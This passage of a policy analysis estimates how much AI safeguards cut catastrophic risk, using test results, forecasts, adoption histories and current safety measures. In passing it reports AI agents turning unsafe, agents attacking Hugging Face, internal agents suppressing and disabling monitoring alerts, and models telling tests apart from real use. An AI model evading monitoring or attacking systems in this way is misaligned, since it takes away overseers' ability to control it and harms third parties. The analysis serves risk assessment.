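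Researchers can also attack a safeguard and record how often the attacks succeed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests of a fixed safety instruction added to the prompts of AI agents whose behaviour had become unsafe as they built up memories. In service and medical tasks, the instruction lowered the rate of unsafe responses by at most 30%, which is less than one halving even on the test. Two models, Qwen3-max and Grok-4, still failed in every service case, and some models behaved worse with the instruction than without it.

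Even a much better test score would not measure the share of catastrophic risk that a safeguard removes. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests cuts their success rate by 6.64 halvings on the test. But someone who can make a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, a reduction of only 0.66 of a halving. Test scores also weight every request equally, while most of the catastrophic risk probably comes from a few skilled and patient people. A filter may be least likely to stop these people, and they may not need the model's help anyway.

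A trial with people doing real work measures something closer to the outcome that matters. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry and colleagues report that 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five people) completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025 (about four people). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely.

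The organisers had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models. If unrestricted access gave novices no advantage at these tasks, safeguards that blocked access could not have removed much of the risk from novices. That may no longer be true with newer models. The same safeguard can remove more risk as models become more dangerous.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated with newer models and had different results. The answers roughly relate laboratory success to outbreak risk. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others, the median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A tenfold increase in the success rate therefore went with about four times the risk. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a safeguard that cut novices' success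 rate from 50% to 5% would halve outbreak risk about 2.1 times, rather than the 3.3 times that the success rate itself was halved. One reason for the difference may be that the forecast includes laboratory accidents, which restricting novices' use of AI would do little to prevent.

### How far the estimates agree

The forecasts in the table above for whole packages of measures range from 0.8 to 1.64 halvings, which suggests that a single measure usually contributes less than one. The agreement among the four figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them are judgements rather than measurements, and people without data may naturally guess that a serious effort would roughly halve a risk.

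Safeguards look better in ratings and forecasts than in tests, largely because the questions differ. Uuk and colleagues asked about measures that companies carry out well, and the biological forecasts assumed that companies had adopted protection against jailbreaks, whereas testers check whether a particular safeguard works. An analyst can combine the two by taking the effect of a working safeguard from a forecast and reducing it according to how often the safeguard fails in tests.

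The ranges around the figures are wide. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%. That is a factor of 200, or 7.6 halvings, far more than any safeguard in the table provides. But two people who disagree 200-fold about the risk might still agree that screening would halve it. To find out, researchers need to calculate the ratio for each forecaster separately, because the medians don't show how much people disagree about the effect. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues draw all the factors from one expert at a time when they simulate their cyber models, to keep each person's estimates together.

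The panel of 272 experts put the risk of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks without pragmatic efforts at 21% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. If the risk with those efforts stays at 12%, their effect is between 0.33 and 1.2 halvings. The true range is probably narrower, because an expert who gave a high figure without the efforts probably gave a high one with them too. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty about the panel's average, and the whole panel could be wrong.

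The laboratory trial is a rare case in which people could check their forecasts against a result. Virologists predicted that 40% of the novices with AI would succeed, and superforecasters predicted 16%, but only 5.2% did. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, while participants in the earlier study underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test. An analyst therefore can't correct experts' errors by shifting all their estimates in one direction.

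### When a measure raises the risk

A measure can do direct harm, like the safety instruction that made some models behave worse. It can also raise the risk through offsetting behaviour, in which people respond to greater protection by taking more risk. A company that trusts a new safeguard may release its model sooner, sell it to more customers or let it act with less supervision.

If a safeguard removes a share *s* of the risk from each use of a model, and use grows by a share *g* as a result, then

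multiplier = (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*)

If a safeguard removes 40% of the risk and the company responds by doubling its model's use, the multiplier is 1.2, so the risk is 20% higher than before. The safeguard breaks even when *g* equals *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). Use would have to grow by 67% to cancel out a safeguard that removes 40% of the risk, and by 900% to cancel out one that removes 90%. Risk therefore rises most when a weak safeguard inspires a lot of confidence. The formula assumes that risk grows in proportion to use, which may be roughly right for accidents. It is less plausible for misuse, because the first few customers might already include the one who would cause a catastrophe.

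Audits can have the same problem. Without an audit, a cautious company might hold back four in five dangerous models. If it starts to rely on an audit that catches only half of them, it will release the other half, which is two and a half times as many as before. Some of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed had a related concern that companies assessing their own models may be biased towards approving deployment because they have a financial interest in it.

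Restrictions on AI can also hinder defenders. A filter that blocks questions about hacking may stop an engineer who wants to repair a system as well as a criminal who wants to break into it. The SaferAI models don't include AI-assisted defence, so an analyst who added a filter to them would see only its benefits.

In one of those models, a filter that kept AI away from state-level spies would appear to increase the expected damage from espionage, because the language model's estimates implied that the AI of 2025 would hinder those spies more than help them. Murray and colleagues think this result comes partly from the language model giving ranges that were too narrow, which lowered the averages. An analyst who finds that a measure raises the risk should therefore check whether people would really behave as the estimates imply or whether the estimates are wrong.

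Conditional forecasts can in principle include offsetting behaviour, because a forecaster predicts what will happen after everyone has responded to the measure. Tests of a safeguard leave it out, because they don't measure whether the company responds by using its model more widely. An analyst who takes an effect from a test should record the level of use the estimate is based on, and recalculate the risk if that use grows.

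## How fast technologies and safety measures have spread

Even a safeguard that works well in tests removes no risk until people use it, so an analyst has to estimate how much of the risk it will cover each year. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, so a measure that eventually reaches everyone may contribute very little in its first decade. Energy researchers have studied this problem because climate plans depend on how fast the world can build power plants. There are also useful records of how safety measures spread, above all in American aviation, where airlines and the government set out to cut a risk by 80% with dozens of separate measures.

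### The S-shaped curve

A graph of a technology's use over time usually looks like a stretched S. In the early, formative phase, a few people try the technology, its designers fix problems, and growth is slow and erratic. If the technology takes off, its use grows by a similar percentage each year. Growth eventually slows as the market fills up, which is called saturation.

Researchers commonly describe this pattern with the logistic formula

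*y* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *y* is the level of use in year *t*, *K* is the level at saturation, *b* is the rate constant and *t*₀ is the year in which use reaches half of *K*. Growth is fastest in that year, at *bK* ÷ 4 a year.

The formula also gives the time a technology takes to grow from 10% to 90% of *K*. The exponential term equals 9 at 10%, which occurs (ln 9) ÷ *b* years before *t*₀, and 1/9 at 90%, which occurs the same number of years after *t*₀. The interval is therefore 2 × (ln 9) ÷ *b*, or about 4.39 ÷ *b*, years. If *b* is 0.44 a year, growth from 10% to 90% takes about ten years.

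Getting from 1% to 10% takes another 2.40 ÷ *b*, or about five and a half years in this example. The period before 1% is harder to predict, and trying to skip it can be a mistake. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, warns against making a technology's units much larger before people have experimented with small ones.

The slow start has a large effect on a wedge analysis. Suppose a perfect safeguard covers 1% of the risk today and follows the ten-year curve towards full coverage. After a decade, it covers 45% of the risk. But if the yearly risk is constant, the safeguard's contribution depends on its average coverage over the decade, which is only 13%. It therefore provides 0.21 of a halving, but an analyst who used the final coverage would calculate 0.86. If coverage rose to 45% in a straight line, like the wedges in the 2004 climate plan, it would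 average more than 22%. Final coverage is a better guide than average coverage only if most of the danger falls near the end of the decade.

### Size and duration in energy history

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, tested whether climate scenarios assume believable growth. They fitted logistic curves to eight technologies: oil refineries, coal, gas, nuclear and wind power, passenger jets, cars, and compact fluorescent light bulbs. To compare them, they measured each technology's total capacity to convert energy, in megawatts. They then divided each curve's saturation level by primary energy use at the time the technology was growing fastest, because a given capacity represents more growth relative to a smaller energy system.

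Technologies that grew larger took longer to do so. In the regions that adopted each technology first, the relationship was approximately

normalised *K* = 25.74 × *e*^(0.15Δ*t*)

where Δ*t* is the number of years from 10% to 90%. By this formula, a technology that ends up ten times as large needs about 15 more years. Worldwide, the time from 10% to 90% ranged from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 for cars, which means rate constants of about 0.23 and 0.07.

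Wilson and his co-authors then fitted the same curves to eight scenarios for the 21st century. Growth in the scenarios was generally more conservative than historical growth. Nuclear power, for example, took more than 85 years to grow from 10% to 90% in every scenario, even though its total capacity grew from about 0.4 terawatts in 2000 to between 11 and 25. One possible reason is that energy modelers limit how much a technology can grow each year, to stop the model from switching to the cheapest option immediately.

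The evidence for this is thin, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. They had only eight historical data points, and the difference shrank when they compared the scenarios with power stations alone.

### The fastest growth of wind and solar power

A later study, *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Aleh Cherp and colleagues measured how quickly each country's wind and solar power grew at its peak, as a share of the country's total electricity supply, so that large and small countries could be compared. According to their summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, they studied the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity.

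| Yearly growth as a share of electricity supply | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Typical national peak | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Middle half of countries | 0.6–1.1% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Highest national peak mentioned | 2.6% (Ireland) | 1.8% (Chile) |
| Global growth that half of 1.5°C scenarios exceed | 1.3% | 1.4% |

In large countries, wind power rarely grew faster than 1.5% a year, and solar power rarely grew faster than 1.1%. At least half of the scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C or 2°C required faster growth across the whole world, or a continent-sized region, than any large country had achieved.

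Cherp and colleagues found no sign that countries that adopted wind and solar power later caught up quickly by learning from the pioneers, although many people had expected them to. Solar power even seemed to grow more slowly in the latecomers. The researchers suggest that the conditions that delayed wind and solar power in these countries, such as less favourable politics, also slowed their growth afterwards. If AI safeguards spread the same way, an analyst can't assume that a reluctant government will adopt them quickly once others have worked out how.

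The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. On a logistic curve, the peak yearly growth is about 1.1 × *K* ÷ Δ*t*. A technology that ends up supplying 60% of electricity and takes 40 years to grow from 10% to 90% of that share peaks at 1.6 percentage points a year. One that ends up at 10% and takes 15 years peaks at 0.7. A scenario can therefore give a technology plenty of time to reach its final size, as Wilson and his co-authors found, and still require record growth in its peak years.

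Solar power has since grown faster than the 2021 figures suggest. If solar panels run at about a seventh of their capacity on average, the 600 gigawatts added worldwide in 2024 can generate roughly 2% of the world's electricity. That is well above the peak rate of any large country in the study. Cherp and colleagues had concluded that growth was no longer accelerating in most countries where wind and solar had taken off. But a temporary slowdown can look just like the middle of an S-curve, and an analyst who mistakes one for the other will underestimate the final level.

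### Carbon capture and its failed plans

Carbon capture is a closer comparison for AI safety measures than solar power, because companies have little reason to pay for it unless governments make them. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) estimated how fast carbon capture could grow in each phase of the S-curve.

For the years to 2030, the researchers started with the carbon capture projects that companies had announced and asked how many would fail. Of the carbon capture capacity planned between 1972 and 2018, 88% was never built. Early American nuclear plants, which were also large, complicated and expensive, had a failure rate of 45%. For the 2030s, the researchers used the growth of nuclear, wind and solar power when each had reached a similar share of its market. After 2040, they used the highest yearly additions of the same three technologies,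 again relative to market size. For power stations, the market was total electricity supply, and for carbon capture it was mainly the emissions from industries that could use it.

| Period | Evidence used | Feasible carbon capture |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | Announced projects and past failure rates of 45–88% | 0.07–0.37 billion tonnes a year by 2030 |
| 2030–2040 | Early growth of nuclear, wind and solar power, at 22–41% a year | 0.95–4.3 billion tonnes a year by 2040 |
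| After 2040 | Peak growth of nuclear, wind and solar power | Under 600 billion tonnes in total by 2100 |

Even the figure of 0.37 billion tonnes assumes that companies double their plans by 2025 and that only 45% of those plans fail. 10% of the climate scenarios passed all three tests. Of the 1.5°C scenarios, 76% failed the first test because they required more carbon capture by 2030 than companies could plausibly build.

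Kazlou and colleagues also tried 36 combinations of plans, failure rates and growth rates to see how much their results depended on their assumptions. The most generous combination assumed that no project would fail and that carbon capture would grow as fast as the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power-station smoke did. About half of the scenarios passed under this combination, but the researchers consider it highly unrealistic because scrubbers are cheaper and simpler than carbon capture and don't need pipelines or underground storage. They suspect that even comparisons with nuclear and wind power may be too optimistic, because energy crises helped both to grow.

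The same discount applies to an AI safety plan. Suppose companies announce plans that would extend a safeguard to 60% of the risk, and the safeguard cuts the risk it covers by 50%. Full coverage as planned would provide 0.51 of a halving. If 45% of the planned coverage never happens, the safeguard covers 33% of the risk and provides 0.26 of a halving. If 88% never happens, it provides only 0.05. Nobody knows the right failure rate for AI, but it is unlikely to be zero.

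Riahi, Clarke and colleagues took a similar approach in *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, checking a much larger set of nearly 1,600 scenarios against limits on what the world can build by 2030. Carbon capture projects take at least five years to plan and build, so any project not announced by 2025 will come too late. The stricter limit counts all projects under construction but only a fifth of those awaiting a final investment decision, which comes to 152 million tonnes a year. The looser limit counts every announced project in full and adds a tenth, which comes to 458 million tonnes a year. Of the 1,550 scenarios they could check, 489 exceeded even the looser limit.

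Wind and solar projects take less time, so Riahi and colleagues based those limits on market forecasts. They also set lower limits, because some scenarios assume less wind and solar power than the world is almost certain to have. Their plausible range for solar in 2030 is about 4,350 to 8,160 gigawatts. An analyst of AI risk could sort safeguards the same way, giving full credit to those already in use, most of the credit to those companies are now installing, and only a fraction to promises without a budget.

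### Cars, websites and vaccines

Most car safety features spread slowly because people keep their cars for a long time. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, went on sale in the mid-1990s. American regulators required it in all new cars from the 2012 model year, about 17 years later. But each year Americans buy enough new vehicles to replace only about 6% of those on the road. Even if they scrapped the oldest vehicles first, it would take roughly another 17 years to replace every vehicle built before the rule. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, estimated in 2012 that a new safety feature typically takes about three decades to spread through the fleet.

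Newer cars tend to be driven further each year than older ones, so a new safety feature's share of miles driven rises faster than its share of cars. For a wedge analysis, the relevant figure is the share of the crashes the feature could prevent that would involve cars equipped with it, which may differ from both.

Encryption of web traffic spread just as slowly at first but much faster later. In 1994, the browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In late 2015, HTTPS protected only about 40% of the pages people loaded in Firefox, but by early 2020 it protected about 80%. On a logistic curve, growth at that pace would take about ten years to go from 10% to 90%.

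Lower cost and central control explain much of the acceleration. Website owners used to pay for the certificates that encryption requires and install them by hand. In late 2015, a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away and automating their installation. In 2018, Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "not secure", so a single software update put pressure on millions of website owners. These changes didn't require new laws or a wait for old equipment to wear out.

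Covid-19 vaccines spread faster still. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain began mass vaccination that December. A year later, more than half of the world's population had received at least one dose. Governments had ordered vaccines before the trials were finished, which let companies build up production early, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. However, this followed a long formative phase in which researchers spent decades working on messenger RNA and years on related coronaviruses. An emergency can shorten the time needed to produce and distribute a measure, but it helps much less if the measure hasn't been invented yet.

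Vaccination also shows why a global average can mislead. At the end of that first year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If a dangerous AI project is most likely to appear where safeguards are adopted last, worldwide adoption figures will overstate how much of the risk the safeguards cover.

A mandate isn't always the fastest way to spread a safety measure. The stability control rule guaranteed that every new car would have the feature, but it came late and didn't cover cars already on the road. Mandates can also fail. American regulators required most new cars of the 1974 model year to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974.

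For AI, the difference between replacing equipment and updating software is probably the most important. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every user overnight, much as Google could change Chrome. Models that people have already downloaded are more like old cars, because the company can't add safety features to them remotely, and unlike cars they don't wear out.

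### An 80% target for American airlines

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of reducing the fatal accident rate by 80% (a factor of five, or 2.32 halvings) within ten years. Later that year, the government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to achieve it. Robert Matthews, a government safety analyst who took part, describes the programme in AeroSafety World (2007).

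The team brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Joining was voluntary, but each organisation sent senior officials who could commit it to action, and everyone had to support a decision once the group agreed on it.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team used the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of 1987 to 1996 as its baseline. Accidents in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground or lost control in flight caused 62% of airline deaths worldwide in that decade, according to figures the team presented. The team started with these two kinds of accident and with accidents during approach and landing.

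For each kind of accident, a group of specialists read investigation reports, reconstructed the chain of events, and proposed a remedy for every problem they found. They studied ten flights into terrain and proposed 106 remedies, each with a score for effectiveness. They proposed another 192 for approach and landing accidents, and 292 for loss of control.

Another group then judged whether each remedy was feasible by asking if it was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable in time and acceptable to the public, and if it could avoid a lengthy regulatory process. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT) Results and Analysis* (2001) ranks remedies by effectiveness multiplied by feasibility. Multiplying makes sense because an effective remedy is worth nothing if nobody can introduce it. The specialists eventually proposed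 more than 900 remedies, from which the team made a plan of about 70 projects, such as terrain warning systems, standard cockpit procedures and better pilot training.

A permanent group of analysts compared projects across all kinds of accidents. They weighted each past accident by severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. They also accounted for how far the industry had implemented the projects, with separate totals for 2007 and 2020.

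An example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation works. Suppose the record contains three accidents with severity weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 1.6. A new warning system would have had a 60% chance of preventing the first, a 20% chance of preventing the second and no chance of preventing the third. If every aircraft had the system, it would remove (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 1.6, or 44% of the risk. If half of the fleet had it, and those aircraft faced half of the risk, it would remove 22%. An AI wedge analysis also needs to multiply a measure's effect by its coverage.

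The team also rejected projects that cost too much for the safety they added. AeroSafety World reports an estimated cost of $540 million over 13 years for the whole plan and expected savings of more than $670 million a year from fewer accidents.

### Planned and achieved reductions

The published results mix two kinds of figure. Some are the analysts' estimates of what the projects achieved, and others come from accident records.

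| Figure | Reduction | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the ten years to 2007 | 80% | 2.32 |
| Estimated effect of the projects by 2007 | 73% | 1.89 |
| Projected effect of the projects by 2020 | 74% | 1.94 |
| Recorded fall in the fatal accident rate, 1996–2007 | 82% | 2.47 |
| Recorded fall in fatality risk, 1998–2008 | 83% | 2.56 |

Whether the programme met its target depends on which figure one uses. AeroSafety World reports the 73% and says that the team fell just short. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* gives 83% and credits all of it to the team's projects. *Out Front on Airline Safety*, from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, is probably more careful. It attributes the 83% to the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. If the 73% estimate is right, those other changes contributed roughly 0.7 of a halving.

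The recorded fall is also less precise than it looks, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate considerably. The team began its work after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Even so, a fall of more than 80% is too large to dismiss as luck, and the estimates from individual projects were reasonably close to it.

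The programme had advantages that AI safety lacks. It dealt with a fairly small number of airlines and manufacturers, who all lose money and customers when aircraft crash. The same government initiative set a much lower goal for general aviation, which includes private flying. That goal was to reduce fatal accidents by about 20%, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by congressional auditors. One reason may be that private flying involves many more owners and pilots.

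Above all, the analysts could study real accidents. GAO reported that the initiative addressed the problems behind more than three-quarters of the fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no similar record to study. As flying became safer, the aviation team also began to run out of accidents to learn from, so it turned to incidents that could have become accidents. AI companies could study such near misses from the start if they recorded and shared them.

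The remaining risk also took longer to reduce. The risk had halved about two and a half times in a decade, but the team's next goal was to halve it once more over the fifteen years from 2010 to 2025.

### The technologies missing from the record

Most growth studies suffer from survivorship bias, meaning they draw conclusions from successes because the failures are no longer visible. Wilson and his co-authors studied eight technologies that all became widely used, since nobody can reliably fit an S-curve to one that never took off. Their figures therefore describe how long a technology takes to spread if it does, but not how likely it is to spread.

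Carbon capture shows how far deployment can fall short of plans. If companies had built every project in the first wave of plans, the world could have captured about 0.27 billion tonnes a year by the early 2020s, but actual capacity was about 0.04 billion. Today's plans for 2030 look very promising, but a summary of the research, also titled *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, notes that plans looked just as promising in 2010.

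Successful technologies may also have failed earlier. General Motors sold cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, found few buyers and gave up. Airbags returned in the 1980s and later became compulsory. A study that measured their spread only from the 1980s would leave out the failed attempt and overstate how fast they spread.

An analyst can correct for this by multiplying the coverage expected from successful cases by the probability that the measure catches on. Suppose successful safeguards reach 60% coverage in ten years, but half of all comparable safeguards never catch on. Expected coverage is then 30%. For a safeguard with an effect of 50%, this lowers the expected contribution from 0.51 of a halving to 0.23.

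A single political event, such as a change of government, may also prevent several measures from being widely adopted, before any of them has been tested. Suppose a plan contains three measures, each of which has a 50% chance of being widely adopted and would then halve the remaining risk. If their chances are independent, the expected risk falls to 42% of its original level. If either all three are adopted or none are, it falls only to 56%.

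Leaving out incomplete cases can also make growth look slower than it is. Wilson and his co-authors excluded solar power because it was still growing exponentially with no visible plateau, and it went on to grow faster than almost anyone had expected. A high failure rate for individual projects can also make growth look slower than it is. If a company abandons one filter design and installs another, the first project is counted as a failure, even though users still get a filter.

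The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison. For the same announced carbon capture plans, applying the failure rate of past carbon capture projects gives a forecast of 0.07 billion tonnes a year by 2030, while applying the failure rate of early American nuclear plants gives 0.2 billion. An analyst who wants to use history to forecast the spread of a new AI safeguard should try several comparisons, including some measures that failed, and use the full range of results in the calculation.

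## How fast AI safety measures are being put in place

Several AI safety measures have now been in use long enough to have their own adoption records, so analysts don't have to forecast their spread entirely from the history of cars and carbon capture. Nobody has measured what share of the risk these measures cover, so the table counts companies or sales instead.

| Measure | First use | Coverage in late 2026 | Wide coverage |
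|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | September 2023 | Most leading developers | Already wide, and compulsory for large developers in New York from January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Early 2023, informally | Several large developers, with employee-like access at one | No date, but six companies have pledged it |
| Binding law on advanced AI | August 2025 (European Union) | European Union and California | New York and Illinois from January 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 |
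| DNA-synthesis screening | 2009 | Perhaps 80% of the market, mostly voluntary | No date |
| Protection of model weights | May 2025, under a published company standard | Some leading developers, but not against the most capable states | No date |
| Checks built into chips | Late 2025, as an option | Very little | No date |

### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

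Companies may publish a safety framework before they fully implement it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that Google DeepMind released its framework in 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. A framework takes effect when it influences what a company does with a particular model. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, for example, OpenAI reports that neither of two new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that it therefore gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. Outsiders can tell from this that OpenAI applied its procedure, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level.

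Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that work, later said the company hadn't kept its word, and Sam Altman then reaffirmed the promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. An analyst who gave either promise full credit would have counted a reduction in risk that might never happen.

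### Evaluators from outside the company

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began by examining GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023, when METR was still part of another organisation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access. By 2025 outside testing was more routine. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among its testers, and says that assessors received both early and final versions of o3.

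These tests mostly concerned models that companies were about to sell. But a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

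In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner within a week, and on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, it announced that METR had started. Six METR employees have offices, company laptops and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. It is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

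OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
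- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports, however, that Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

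By a strict count, one company had employee-like evaluation by late 2026. The voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed at the White House in September is weaker, requiring only that each company work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company.

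Outside evaluation has reached more companies, but the tests may have become less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. In a wedge analysis, evaluation's effect may have fallen even as its coverage rose, so an analyst can't assume that its contribution has grown.

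### Binding law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the act.

American states have moved faster. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and the state opened a registration portal that November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The act takes effect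 on 1 January 2027. A similar law in Illinois takes effect the same day and also requires independent audits from 2028.

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if people develop, deploy or operate that model at least partly in New York. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework that covers outside evaluation and the security of model weights, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter for loss of control because an AI system could escape from a company before any customer has used it.

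These laws mainly make voluntary measures compulsory, which makes the measures harder for a company to abandon but not necessarily more effective. New York can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause pledge under this law too. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company in the larger category, whereas the European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

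Governments can sometimes act without a new law. On 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's attorney general sued the company under existing public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. A court case may take years, but the threat of one can affect a company's behaviour sooner.

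The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company could truthfully report that it monitors every agent even if the agents that most need monitoring could turn it off.

### DNA screening, model weights and chips

DNA-synthesis screening is the oldest measure in the table, and its history is discouraging. In 2009 a group of manufacturers agreed to check customers and orders, and its members are often said to supply about 80% of the market. A terrorist would presumably order from the other 20%, so screening may cover much less than 80% of the risk. In 2024 the American government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, starting in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.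 The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal is not yet law.

The screening software itself has improved much faster. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxins so that the software failed to recognise them. The software's makers released patches before the researchers published their results in October 2025, though the patched versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

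Model weights are the files that contain what a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic described a stricter security standard in its first framework in September 2023 and put it into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Shortly before the release, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated attacks by insiders. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, described five levels of security. They judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth, which should stop most attacks by the most capable states, and that reaching it would require new technology and help from governments.

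Checks built into chips could show where a chip is or what someone is using it for, which would make it possible to enforce limits on AI development. In late 2025, Nvidia developed software that lets customers confirm where their chips are, but using it is optional. Stronger checks, such as one that prevents a chip from being used in an unauthorised training run, are still at the research stage.

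A requirement to build a safety check into new AI chips would spread through data centres faster than a new safety feature spreads through cars, because the stock of chips is growing so quickly. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip includes the check, chips with the check will provide 75% of the total after two years. But the old chips will still provide as much computing power as before, and better software will let their owners do more with it. A dangerous project that needs only the old chips would therefore face no new obstacle.

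### Capabilities that double every four months

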